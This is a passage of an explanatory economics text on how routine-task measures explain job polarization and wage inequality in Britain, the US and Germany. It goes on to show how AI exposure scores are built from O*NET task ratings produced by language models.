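Clerical and sales work had by far the highest routine score and grew the most. The group is broad, and growth in sales jobs or service industries may have outweighed cuts in clerical work. Clerks may also have kept their jobs because their tasks changed, which a 1979 score doesn't reflect. The routine-task model alone doesn't predict whether an occupation with a high routine score will shrink or change its tasks.

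### Ranking jobs by pay or by education

Salvatori (2015), in *The Anatomy of Job Polarisation in the UK*, found that the employment share of occupations in the middle six tenths of the 1979 pay ranking had fallen by 19 percentage points by 2012. The top two tenths gained 16 of those points and the bottom two tenths gained only 3.

When he ranked occupations by workers' education, the polarization disappeared. The least educated tenth lost the most employment and the most educated gained the most. Factory operatives account for much of the difference, because they had little schooling but fairly good pay. In 1993, 68 percent of them were in the bottom fifth of the education ranking, and only 13 percent were in the bottom fifth by pay. Care and sales workers, by contrast, had low pay but middling education.

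Which ranking to use depends on the question. Pay is the better guide to whether good or bad jobs are growing, but it is a doubtful guide to whether employers want more skill, since a strong union or dangerous conditions can raise an operative's wage.

Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn raise a different objection to the American evidence. They sort workers by their own wages instead of their occupation's average wage, and question whether employment polarized at all. Suppose a low-paid care occupation adds 100 workers, 40 of whom are supervisors earning mid-level wages. Sorting by occupation gives 100 new low-paid jobs, while sorting by individual wages gives 60.

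Goos and Manning had anticipated part of this problem. They calculated how each British occupation's workers were spread across the pay distribution in 1976, then let the size of each occupation change while holding that spread fixed. Predicted employment still grew below the 11th percentile and above the 86th, and fell in between. This answers the complaint that an occupation's average wage hides a range of wages. But because the spread is fixed, the calculation can't show whether the workers who joined a growing occupation earned more or less than those already in it, the question central to Hunt and Nunn's objection.

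### Changes in occupation codes

Statistical agencies revise their occupation codes every decade or so, and researchers have to translate the old codes into the new ones. Suppose a new classification splits the old code "clerk" into office managers and office assistants. If 30 percent of clerks were reclassified as managers, a researcher might apply that percentage to every earlier year. But if graduates were more likely to be managers and there were fewer graduates in earlier years, this method would count too many managers in the past and understate their later growth.

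The British survey used four occupational classifications between 1979 and 2012. Salvatori translated between them with and without accounting for education, and found polarization either way. He also found it between 2002 and 2011, when the survey used a single classification and no translation was needed. This answers the objection well for Britain, but he notes that the choice of translation has changed researchers' conclusions in the United States.

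### Graduates, women and immigrants

The makeup of the workforce changed along with the jobs. To measure how much this contributed to the growth and decline of occupations, Salvatori divided workers into 48 groups by education, age, sex and immigrant status. He separated the effect of changes in each group's size from the effect of changes in the jobs its members held.

The growing number of graduates accounts for all the growth in top occupations. On its own, it would have added 16.6 points, but graduates' shift toward lower-ranked jobs subtracted 1.5. Non-graduates account for all the decline in middle occupations, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because the rest moved from those occupations into low-paid ones. Immigrants account for about four fifths of the net growth in bottom occupations. Salvatori found no clear polarization within any education group and concluded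 that technology was probably not the main cause of these changes in Britain.

However, his calculation can't fully separate supply from demand. If young people went to university because professional jobs were multiplying, the calculation would still attribute the growth in those jobs to the supply of graduates. It is harder to explain by education policy why non-graduates moved from the middle to the bottom, a shift we would expect if routine jobs were disappearing.

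The growing number of women in paid work explains less of the polarization. Goos and Manning calculated how British employment would have changed if only the age and sex of the workforce had changed, with each group keeping its 1979 mix of occupations. The resulting U-shaped curve was less than a fifth as curved as the actual one. They also examined men's employment separately and found that it had polarized too, more markedly than women's.

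Black and Spitz-Oener found a pronounced relative decline in routine tasks among German women and little change among men. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) found a similar difference. Between 1980 and 2009, the average routine cognitive score fell by about 20 percentile points for American women and 7 for men, as women left clerical work and entered professional and managerial jobs.

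### The pattern after 2000

The Center for American Progress (2010) reported that professional, technical and managerial jobs had grown in the United States, and that food service, personal care and protective service jobs had grown since the late 1980s. Clerical, sales and production jobs were declining. Autor and Price extended the task measures of Autor and colleagues to 2009 to see whether such shifts had continued. Their scores are percentiles of the 1960 distribution and reflect movement between occupations.

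| Task category | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 50.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 50.0 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Nonroutine manual | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Routine work kept falling after 2000, as the model predicts. Nonroutine manual work stopped its long decline and rose slightly. Analytic and interactive work stopped growing. The model did not predict this, but the change fits the fall in demand for cognitive work that Beaudry and colleagues describe.

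The American pattern therefore changed from decade to decade, and only the 1990s match the textbook picture of growth in both high-paid and low-paid occupations. In Salvatori's summary of the research, employment shifted toward high-skill occupations in the 1980s and polarized in the 1990s. In the 2000s it moved toward low-paid occupations, until the best-paid ones began to recover some of their share around the Great Recession.

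Employment in Britain polarized in all three decades, and its top occupations kept growing in the 2000s while American ones stalled. Both countries had access to the same computers, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Salvatori points to Britain's expansion of higher education in the early 1990s, which produced many graduates just before the two countries diverged.

In Germany, Spain and Sweden, employment shifted toward better jobs instead, although factory and clerical work declined there too. This is hard to reconcile with the widespread polarization that Goos and colleagues report, but the disagreement is mostly about low-paid jobs. Countries can lose similar routine jobs while creating different numbers of service jobs. Senftleben-König and Wielandt suggest that high payroll taxes in Germany make services expensive, so households do more of their own cooking and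 cleaning. The decline of clerical and factory work is thus a more general finding than the growth of low-paid work. The evidence for both is strongest before 2012, when the British series ends.

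## Explaining wages with tasks

Linking tasks to pay is harder than linking them to employment, which only requires counting people. Pay reflects workers' abilities as well as their tasks, and workers choose their jobs. When the pay for a task falls, some of the people who do it leave, and those who stay may differ from those who go.

Economists call what an occupation pays per unit of skill its skill price. Suppose a town has two occupations, machine operating, which is routine, and care work. Fifty people have 1 unit of machine-operating skill and another fifty have 2 units. All hundred would have 0.95 units of skill as carers. Fifty experienced carers have 1.2 units of care skill and little ability with machines. Both occupations pay €10 an hour per unit of skill until better machines cut the price of operating skill to €9.

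| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per unit of skill, machine operating | €10 | €9 |
| Pay per unit of skill, care work | €10 | €10 |
| Machine operators | 100 | 50 |
| Carers | 50 | 100 |
| Average hourly pay, machine operating | €15.00 | €18.00 |
| Average hourly pay, care work | €12.00 | €10.75 |

The less skilled operators would earn €9 if they stayed, so they move to care work for €9.50. The better operators stay, and their pay falls from €20 to €18. Average pay in machine operating still rises by 20 percent, because the lower-paid half has left. Average pay in care work falls by about 10 percent, although no experienced carer's pay has fallen. A researcher comparing the averages would conclude that routine work had become more valuable, even though its price had fallen by 10 percent.

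### Tasks come in bundles

Economists usually estimate the return to schooling by regressing pay on education and experience. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2009) explain why this approach fails for tasks. A year of schooling means giving up a year's income, so competition should make the reward for that year similar in every job. Tasks are not an investment of this kind, and workers can change their tasks when the job changes. Workers also can't separate the tasks that make up a job. A flight attendant has to deal with passengers and do physical work, even if she is much better at one than the other.

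In their model, a worker's pay in an occupation is

log wage = a + λ₁ × skill at task 1 + λ₂ × skill at task 2 + …

Each occupation has its own values of a and λ, so analytic or physical work is rewarded differently in each and has no single price. Workers differ in their skills, and each takes the occupation in which the total is highest. People therefore tend to work where the market rewards what they do well.

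A regression that leaves this out can even give the wrong sign. Suppose two builders have scores of 6 and 8 for physical work and earn €19 and €20 an hour, while two engineers have scores of 1 and 2 and earn €34 and €35. Within each occupation, the person with the higher score earns more. But a regression on all four people shows hourly pay falling by about €2.50 for each extra point, because the engineers have low scores and earn more for other reasons.

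The model makes one testable prediction. If one occupation offered higher basic pay and higher rewards for every task than another, nobody would choose the second. Among occupations that people actually hold, one that rewards a task more must therefore reward some other task less or offer lower basic pay. Autor and Handel estimated the rewards separately in 91 occupations and compared them in pairs. In the estimates least sensitive to extreme values, four of the six relationships were negative, two of them strongly. Occupations that rewarded physical work most rewarded analytic work comparatively little.

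This evidence gives the model modest support. Autor and Handel had to estimate four numbers for each occupation, and the typical occupation had only eight workers in the sample. In most occupations the estimated reward for physical work was also negative, which the model rules out if taken literally. The researchers suspect this is because workers with fewer unmeasured skills end up in physically demanding jobs.

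### Pay differences within an occupation

The same survey gives better evidence on a simpler question, whether tasks help predict pay among people in the same occupation. Autor and Handel scored 928 American workers on cognitive, interpersonal and physical tasks. Before any other adjustment, workers one standard deviation above average on cognitive tasks earned about 22 percent more, and those one standard deviation above average on physical tasks earned about 24 percent less. The three scores accounted for 33 percent of the variation in log pay, compared with 38 percent for education, experience, sex and other personal characteristics, and 57 percent for occupation.

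The differences were smaller among people in the same occupation, but they remained. One standard deviation more cognitive work went with about 8 percent higher pay, and one standard deviation more physical work with about 13 percent lower pay. Also adjusting for education and personal characteristics reduced these gaps only slightly. Autor and Handel (2013) reached the same conclusion in the published article, which uses analytic, routine and manual scores.

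Individual workers' scores and occupational averages each predicted pay when the calculation included both, and the two relationships were about equally strong. O\*NET's cognitive score predicted pay on its own, but it was no longer statistically significant once the calculation included the occupational averages from this small survey.

These figures don't measure how much more a worker would earn by taking on more analytic tasks. Employers may give the harder problems to people who were already better paid because they were more capable. The pencil study showed that an activity can easily be associated with high pay without causing it. Autor and Handel can't rule out that explanation for their results, though they doubt it accounts for most of what they found. Still, a study based on occupational averages misses part of the connection between tasks and pay.

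### Tasks and the American wage structure

Because workers in the same occupation differ in skill, a change in the reward for a task should alter the spread of pay within the occupation as well as its average. Suppose the best machine operator in a factory has two more units of skill than the worst, and each unit adds €3 an hour to pay. If computers cut that reward to €2, the pay gap between the two operators shrinks from €6 to €4 an hour.

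Sergio Firpo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux (2011) used this idea in *Occupational Tasks and Changes in the Wage Structure*. They combined three decades of American household survey data with O\*NET scores for how easily machines could do an occupation's work and how easily firms could move it abroad. They separated changes across the wage distribution into those caused by changes in who was working and those caused by changes in how education, union membership and tasks affected pay. They concluded that technology and the decline of unions were both central in the 1980s and 1990s, and that offshoring became important from the 1990s. Because the O\*NET scores were fixed, they could measure changes in how tasks affected pay but not changes in the tasks themselves.

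David Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, measured workers' own skills as well as the content of their jobs. This avoids part of the selection problem, because a sociable person stays sociable after changing occupation. He compared two generations of young Americans and found that social skills raised pay much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points.

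Deming's explanation is that people in a team trade tasks so that each does what they do best, and social skills make this trading easier. Suppose two colleagues could produce €10 more an hour by dividing up their work. Specializing is hardly worthwhile if they lose €8 of that to misunderstandings, but well worthwhile if they lose only €2. His comparison of the generations is less exact than his employment figures because the two surveys asked different questions about sociability.

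Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) attribute much more of the change in pay to automation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. For each group they estimated how many of its tasks machines had taken over:

task displacement = Σ (share of the group's pay from an industry × its specialization in routine jobs there × fall in labor's share of the industry's income due to automation)

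Suppose a group earns 40 percent of its pay in car manufacturing and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the industry's average worker. If automation cuts labor's share of the industry's income by 20 percent, and no other industry automates, the group's task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 = 12 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the groups with the most displacement fell furthest behind in pay. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to these groups falling behind.

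This method has an advantage over comparing occupations. A 40-year-old man without a degree who moves from a factory to a warehouse stays in the same group, so his move can't raise average pay in one group and lower it in another. But the makeup of education groups does change. As more people go to college, those without degrees may become a less able group on average, in which case some of their relative decline in pay would have happened without automation. The estimate also covers only differences between groups, while much inequality is within them. In West Germany, Dustmann and colleagues found that 86 percent of the rise in men's wage inequality between 1975 and 1989, and 65 percent of the rise between 1990 and 2004, was among men of similar age and education.

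Machines can also lower a group's pay without taking over any of its tasks. Autor describes a case where technology makes highly skilled workers more productive, so firms give them some tasks that medium-skilled workers used to do. If the medium-skilled workers can't profitably take over simpler tasks, their wages fall.

### Germany as a test case

Germany is a good place to test these ideas because it has both the task survey and very large wage records. The records Dustmann and colleagues used cover more than 200,000 people a year, compared with about 2,000 in the household survey behind many earlier studies. They show that in the 1980s the wage gap between well-paid men and those in the middle widened, while low-paid men kept pace with the middle. In the 1990s the gap between the middle and the bottom widened too. Between 1993 and 2004, real wages rose by 13 percent at the 85th percentile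 of the male distribution and by 4 percent at the median, but fell by almost 5 percent at the 15th percentile.

Dustmann and colleagues then estimated how much the wage gaps would have widened if the makeup of the workforce had not changed. To make the later workforce resemble the earlier one, they gave more weight to kinds of workers who had become rarer and less to those who had become more common. The table shows the results for men in log points. The upper gap is between the 85th percentile and the median, and the lower gap is between the median and the 15th percentile.

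| Period | Held constant | Upper gap, actual rise | Upper gap, adjusted rise | Lower gap, actual rise | Lower gap, adjusted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Age and education, at 1980 levels | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1990–2000 | Age and education, at 1980 levels | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 1995–2004 | Union coverage, at 1995 levels | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Changes in age and education, mostly the growing number of educated workers, account for about half of the rise in wage inequality at the top in the 1990s and none of the rise at the bottom. Union coverage fell by 14.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2004, which accounts for 28 percent of the rise at the bottom and 13 percent at the top. These union estimates assume that coverage fell for reasons unrelated to inequality. If technology or foreign competition led firms to leave their employer federations, part of the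 effect attributed to falling coverage is due to technology or competition.

The supply of less educated workers also fell. Their share of male employment halved between 1976 and 1990, from 25.6 to 12.5 percent, then fell by only 3.6 points by 2004. Dustmann and colleagues suggest that migrants from East Germany and Eastern Europe slowed the decline. A simple supply-and-demand model with a steady trend in demand explains 94 percent of the movement in the pay gap between workers with and without an apprenticeship, but only 18 percent of the movement in the gap between graduates and everyone else.

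Tasks can mainly explain wage changes in the top half of the distribution. If demand drove wages, pay should have risen most in the parts of the distribution where jobs were growing. Dustmann and colleagues found this pattern above the median in both decades. Below the median, the relationship was negative, so they attributed wage changes there to unions and labor supply instead of technology. But their task evidence fits the polarization account only loosely. In the 1991 task survey, routine work was most common around the 80th percentile of occupational pay, so a fall in its price would have hurt fairly well-paid men more than those in the middle.

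In *Can a Task-Based Approach Explain the Recent Changes in the German Wage Structure?*, Dirk Antonczyk, Bernd Fitzenberger and Ute Leuschner (2009) compared the wages of full-time male workers in 1999 and 2006. They separated the effect of changes in the workers' tasks from that of changes in their personal characteristics. Wage inequality rose noticeably over these years, but task trends were the opposite of those Spitz-Oener had found for earlier decades, and the changes in tasks alone would have reduced inequality. The economists concluded that the task approach could not explain the rise.

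This is a serious result for the theory, but it has two weaknesses. It relies on comparing task scores across waves of the German survey, and changes in the questionnaire may explain part of the reversal. Also, the pay attached to a task in such a study is still an average among the people who do it. If less capable workers leave routine jobs, as in the town with two occupations, that average can hide a fall in the task's price.

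### Separating skill prices from selection

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to recover the price itself. Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran (2022), in *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality*, did this using social security records for West German men aged 25 to 54 in 120 occupations. Between 1985 and 2010, the number of information technology experts rose by 178 percent and the number of machine operators fell by 51 percent, yet average pay grew by about 10 percent in both occupations. Across all 120 occupations, employment growth was unrelated to growth in average pay.

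Pay grew about one percentage point a year faster for men who stayed in an occupation that doubled in size than for men in an occupation of constant size. Average pay by occupation did not show this because workers entering or leaving an occupation tended to be low earners. New entrants earned 21 percent less than the men already there, and those about to leave earned 16 percent less than those who stayed. A growing occupation takes in many low earners, which holds down its average pay, and a shrinking one loses them, which raises its average.

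A worker's pay can grow because his skill grows or because the price of that skill rises. To estimate skill prices, Böhm and colleagues assume that they stayed constant from 1975 to 1984 and attribute all wage growth in that decade to learning. Suppose the pay of young machine operators grew by 3 percent a year in that period and by 2 percent a year in the 1990s. If operators learned at the same rate in both periods, the price of their skill fell by 1 percent a year in the 1990s.

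Nobody observes what men who change occupation would have earned had they stayed, so Böhm and colleagues further assume that the old and new occupations became equally attractive to each man halfway through the year. His wage growth is then the average of the growth he would have had in each. If his potential pay rose by 1 percent in his old occupation and 5 percent in the new one, his actual pay rose by 3 percent.

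With these corrections, skill prices rose in the occupations that grew. Doubling an occupation's workforce lowered its average skill by about 12 percent, enough to offset the effect of the higher skill price on its average wage. About 42 percent of this effect came from age, since entrants and leavers tend to be younger and have had less time to learn. Without the effect, pay differences between occupations would have been 70 percent larger in 2010.

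Changes in skill prices alone account for 60 percent of the widening between the median and the 85th percentile. In the lower half, changes in the workforce and faster learning among middle earners account for 70 percent of the widening. Dustmann and colleagues' conclusion about the bottom therefore largely holds. Their argument from the negative relationship between jobs and pay does not, because selection could have produced that relationship.

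The results depend on the assumption that people learn a job as quickly as they used to. Böhm and colleagues accept that the jobs changed, for example that secretaries now send emails instead of typing letters. But if the new tasks take longer to master, some of the measured change in price is a change in how quickly people learn. They checked whether younger men's pay had grown faster or slower than older men's in the same broad occupations, and found no systematic trend. Also, if prices were already changing before 1985, the estimates show only how much those changes sped up or slowed down.

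The study also infers changes in demand from prices and employment rising together, without measuring technology. The pattern across occupations fits a decline in demand for routine work, but foreign competition could have produced some of it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that demand for occupations shifted than that computers caused the shift.

### The case for institutions

In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt dispute the task-based explanation of wages, arguing that occupational change can't explain the timing of American wage inequality. Employment had been shifting from middle-wage to higher-paid occupations since the 1950s, including during decades when inequality did not rise. The wage gap between the middle and the bottom widened in the 1980s and then stopped widening, although the shift away from middle-wage jobs continued.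 They found no polarization of employment in the 2000s, yet wages at the top kept rising relative to the rest. Pay didn't reliably grow in occupations where employment grew, and most of the increase in inequality occurred within occupations. They give more weight to policy and bargaining power, including the minimum wage and the decline of unions.

Selection is a good explanation for the lack of a link between pay and employment. In Germany, too, average wages showed no connection with job growth, but one appeared when Böhm and colleagues followed individual workers. American researchers have not been able to repeat this analysis in the same detail because, according to Böhm and colleagues, the main American datasets either cover different people each time or track too few people to divide them among detailed occupations.

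Inequality within occupations is also weaker evidence against the task approach than it first appears. Autor and Handel found that workers with the same job title do different tasks and earn different amounts for them, so a change in task prices should alter the spread of pay within an occupation. Atalay and colleagues attribute much of the rise in American earnings inequality to task changes within occupations. But if task prices can affect pay both within and between occupations, almost any pattern of inequality is compatible with them until someone measures the prices. Böhm and colleagues count the work of Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux among studies that found only a small contribution from changes in occupational demand.

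The timing of changes in wage inequality favors the critics' explanation for low-paid workers. The gap between the middle and the bottom widened in the 1980s in the United States and in the 1990s in Germany, although firms in both countries could buy the same computers. Dustmann and colleagues point out that American unions and the real minimum wage declined in the 1980s, while German union coverage fell in the 1990s. Growth in the supply of educated workers also slowed about a decade earlier in the United States than in Germany. At the top, inequality followed a similar path in both countries in both decades, as one would expect from a common technology. Institutions and tasks are therefore better seen as explaining different parts of the wage distribution than as rival explanations of the same change.

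### Which tasks disappear and which spread

David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that when computers take over some of a job's tasks, the difficulty of those tasks determines whether pay rises or falls. A count of the tasks removed leaves this out. Suppose a job has three tasks that require expertise of 2, 3 and 7 on a scale of 10, for an average of 4. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the average rises to 5. Fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the hardest task, the average drops to 2.5. More people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

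Autor and Thompson's main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Computers took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, who became fewer and better paid. Inventory clerks lost more of the tasks that required expertise, and they became more numerous and worse paid. A single score for routine work would have predicted the same change for both jobs. Autor and Thompson also measured the expertise of tasks that entered and left American occupations over four decades, and found that wages and employment generally followed the pattern seen in these two jobs.

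Their account and selection are competing explanations for why average pay can rise in a shrinking routine occupation. Under selection, the average rises because low earners leave, while the pay of those who stay suffers. If expertise is the explanation, the remaining work is harder and those who can do it gain. The German records suggest that selection is more common, since men who stayed in shrinking occupations had slower wage growth than men in growing ones. Expertise may still explain rising pay in some individual occupations, as it seems to for American accounting clerks.

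Pay may also depend on whether other occupations do the same tasks. If many kinds of workers can do a task, an employer can replace one with another, which weakens the workers' bargaining position. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026) tested this in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, using task descriptions for 302 occupations from the 1977 DOT and the 2018 version of O\*NET. They used a language model to judge whether differently worded descriptions in the two databases referred to the same activity. They counted how many other occupations performed each task, and considered an occupation more unique when its tasks appeared in fewer others.

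Tasks became more widely shared across occupations. The published figures imply that a task appeared, on average, in about 0.10 other occupations in 1977 and 0.17 in 2018, so most tasks still belonged to only one occupation. Among the 100 most widely shared tasks, the number involving manual and technical work fell from 49 to 22, while the number involving interpersonal work and communication rose from 22 to 39.

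Occupations that became more unique had faster wage growth between 1980 and 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in uniqueness was associated with about 45 percent higher pay, after adjusting for changes in workers' education, age, sex and race. Without this adjustment, the estimate was about 29 percent, but it was much less precise and the true figure could plausibly be zero. The number of tasks an occupation gained had no clear relationship with pay, but adjusted pay grew more slowly in occupations that gained tasks already common elsewhere or lost tasks that no other occupation performed.

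The size of these effects is hard to believe. Taken literally, the estimate implies that an occupation with 10 percentage points more shared tasks would have 64 percent lower adjusted pay. So few tasks are shared that a difference this large would be extreme for most occupations, and the estimate is a poor guide to what would happen. Some of the apparent spread of tasks across occupations may also come from the databases' wording. The researchers extracted nearly 115,000 tasks from the DOT and about 20,000 from O\*NET, whose descriptions are often broader. A broad phrase such as "reading work orders" fits more occupations than a narrow one about tube tolerances.

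Deming's finding that social skills now earn more is compatible with the spread of interpersonal tasks, because it concerns a person's ability rather than an occupation's tasks. An unusually good negotiator may earn more when more employers need negotiation. But when everyone in an occupation starts advising customers, as workers in many other occupations already do, their pay may not rise. Spitz-Oener's interactive score would rise in either case, so the score alone can't predict how pay will change.

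## Applying task measures to artificial intelligence

Economists designed the routine scores around computers that follow programmers' instructions. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples can do many tasks that those scores count as nonroutine, so researchers have begun to build new measures from the same kinds of job data.

### Where the routine label stops working

In 2003, Autor and colleagues judged that programmed computers could not drive through traffic, read handwriting or form persuasive arguments. Machines now do all three, at least in some settings. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, AI systems transcribe handwritten pages, and language models draft legal briefs. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had AI models rate how much current systems could speed up each task in O\*NET. Preparing legal briefs got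 the highest possible rating, while presenting a case to a judge and jury got the lowest.

Some tasks were considered nonroutine because nobody could write down their rules. Autor (2014) explained in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that a machine that learns from human examples infers the rules itself. A machine may therefore be able to do a task even if nobody can write down its rules.

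Routine scores are a poor guide to which office jobs AI can affect. Gan (2026) found in *Execution and Evaluation* that, across American white-collar occupations, the correlation between routine intensity and the share of tasks that AI can do was only −0.07. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) found in *Nine Raters, One Index* that senior managers, professionals and technicians in Britain were on average at the 69th percentile of AI exposure, while machine operatives, customer service staff and workers in elementary jobs were at the 14th.

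The routine and nonroutine categories still describe the period they were made for, as long as researchers judge tasks by the standards of that period. When Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used an AI model to sort tasks into these categories, they told it to judge each task as people would have before personal computers. They still listed truck driving and reading handwriting on a check as nonroutine in their instructions.

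### Building an exposure score

Most AI exposure scores follow a method that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked whether a language model could cut the time a worker needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. The most widely used ratings are the answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave for the tasks in O\*NET. A task is worth

- 1 if a general-purpose AI system is enough by itself,
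- 0.5 if the system would also need additional software or the ability to interpret images,
- 0 if AI could not halve the time.

The occupation's score is then

exposure = Σ (task's share of the job × task's rating)

The simplest choice is to give every task in an occupation the same share. Bouquet and Sheffi instead estimate the shares from O\*NET's questions about how often workers do each task. They convert the answers into times per year, such as 260 for a daily task and 2,080 for an hourly one. If half of an occupation's workers do a task daily and the rest never do it, the average is 130 times a year. They then divide each task's average by the total for all the occupation's tasks to get its share.

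The table applies this to farm labor contractors, who hire and supervise workers for farms. The shares come from Bouquet and Sheffi, and the AI ratings are invented.

| Task | Share of the job | AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted workers | 24.1% | 0 |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 18.1% | 0.5 |
| Pay wages | 17.5% | 1 |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 14.6% | 0 |
| Recruit and hire farm workers | 12.6% | 0.5 |
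| Furnish tools | 7.3% | 0 |
| Direct and transport workers to sites | 5.9% | 0 |

With equal weights, the score is 2 divided by 7, or 0.29. With the estimated shares, it is 0.175 + 0.5 × (0.181 + 0.126), or 0.33.

The estimated shares equal time shares only if every task takes equally long on each occasion. O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not for how long, and the German survey recorded only whether they did it. If supervising takes three times as long per occasion as the other tasks, the contractors' score falls to 0.22, below the equal-weight result. Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much this matters by assuming that every nonroutine task takes twice as long as a routine one. Their original shares accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the new shares, but only 56 percent when they assumed that nonroutine tasks take five times as long.

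The choice of weights can reverse a finding. With Bouquet and Sheffi's shares, occupations that concentrate on a few tasks pay about 6 percent more for each standard deviation of concentration. With weights from O\*NET's ratings of task importance, they pay about 4 percent less.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

A score of this kind measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Other scores use records of conversations with AI systems. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, matched such records to O\*NET tasks. A task scores 0 if it appears fewer than 100 times in the data, or if GPT-4 rated it 0 in 2023. Other tasks score between 0.5 and 1, and they score higher when people hand them over to Claude instead of working through them with it.

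A score of 0 is hard to interpret because AI may be no help with the task, workers may use a different product, or few people in the occupation may have tried it. In Mouchel and colleagues' data, only 7.6 percent of tasks had a positive score. The usage score also can't be used to test GPT-4's ratings independently, because under the rule about those ratings, a task that GPT-4 wrongly rated 0 keeps a usage score of 0 however often people use Claude for it.

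Recorded use can also overstate exposure, because people may find AI helpful with a task without finishing it in half the time. For example, critical care nurses' task of documenting medical histories has recorded Claude use, although Mouchel and colleagues' models gave it a low exposure rating.

### The credit for software that does not exist yet

The credit of 0.5 for tasks that need additional software is a convention. Researchers choose it based on how much they want to count a gain that depends on software that may not exist. In the contractors' example, raising the credit from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.17 to 0.48.

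Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit and calculated how many American workers count as exposed, meaning that their occupation scores above 0.5. They compared GPT-4's ratings from 2023 with two averages of new ratings from seven AI models. One average weights the models equally, and the other weights them to best match recorded use of Claude. The figures are in millions of workers.

| Credit | GPT-4's ratings | New ratings, equal weights | New ratings, matched to use |
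|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new ratings can imply more exposed workers than the old ones or far fewer, depending on the credit chosen, and no data on AI can settle which credit is right. Earlier task measures also had uncertain categories, and deciding whether calculating was routine could change a conclusion about German jobs. But few of those earlier choices could move the headline figure from 5.5 million workers to 74.1 million.

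Matching the ratings to recorded use also changes which workers count as exposed. With a credit of 0.5, the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in exposed occupations falls from 4.7 percent under GPT-4's ratings to 0.5 percent under the matched ones, while the share of the highest-paid fifth rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. Because 92 percent of tasks have a usage score of 0, the matching gives about half of the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. A government that allocated retraining money by the matched scores would send more of it to well-paid workers, partly because Claude's users tend to have well-paid jobs.

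### AI systems rating their own reach

The DOT relied on human analysts, and Spitz-Oener classified her survey's activities herself. Exposure studies now often use an AI model to judge what AI can do, which is a new source of error.

To measure how much the choice of model matters, Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate the same 44 work activities in each of 25 broad occupational groups, using the same instructions. They then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were similar, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending only on the model. A ranking of jobs by AI exposure is therefore much more trustworthy than an estimate of the percentage of jobs that are "highly exposed."

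Rerunning the same model barely changed the ranking, but switching to another version from the same company could change it as much as switching companies did. Researchers who repeat the ratings with a newer model therefore cannot easily tell whether AI has improved or the rater has changed. Changes in the German questionnaire pose a similar problem, but here the measuring instrument and the technology being measured change together.

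The choice of model can also determine a study's result. Henseke and colleagues found that new job advertisements shifted away from more exposed British occupations after 2022, whichever model supplied the ratings. When they let the trend differ for jobs that people can do from home, the ratings from seven models produced significant results in the opposite direction, while those from two still produced small negative ones.

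Averaging many models reduces the errors that are specific to each, but not the errors they share. All of them may have been trained on the same public discussion about which jobs AI will transform. If that discussion overstates what AI can do in offices, the models' average can overstate it too, even when all nine agree.

### Giving the models evidence

One response is to give the models evidence instead of relying on their training alone. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, gave models news reports and research abstracts about AI, along with O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of the ratings made without this evidence, but less than 1.6 percent of those made with it.

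Stable ratings are easier to check and reproduce, but they may still be wrong. The researchers also reported that human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based rating in over 72 percent of cases where the two methods disagreed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, however, the same team declined to count similar preference tests as evidence, because the team had selected cases that favored its own ratings.

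In a more demanding test in that later study, adding news, job descriptions and step-by-step instructions reduced the average task rating from 0.47 to 0.31, with the seven models weighted equally. The additions did not make the ratings better at distinguishing tasks with recorded Claude use from tasks without it. There is therefore a stronger case for using evidence to restrain inflated ratings than to identify the most exposed tasks. Even the lower average is uncertain, because the news sources cover offices much better than building sites or kitchens.

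### Whose conversations the records contain

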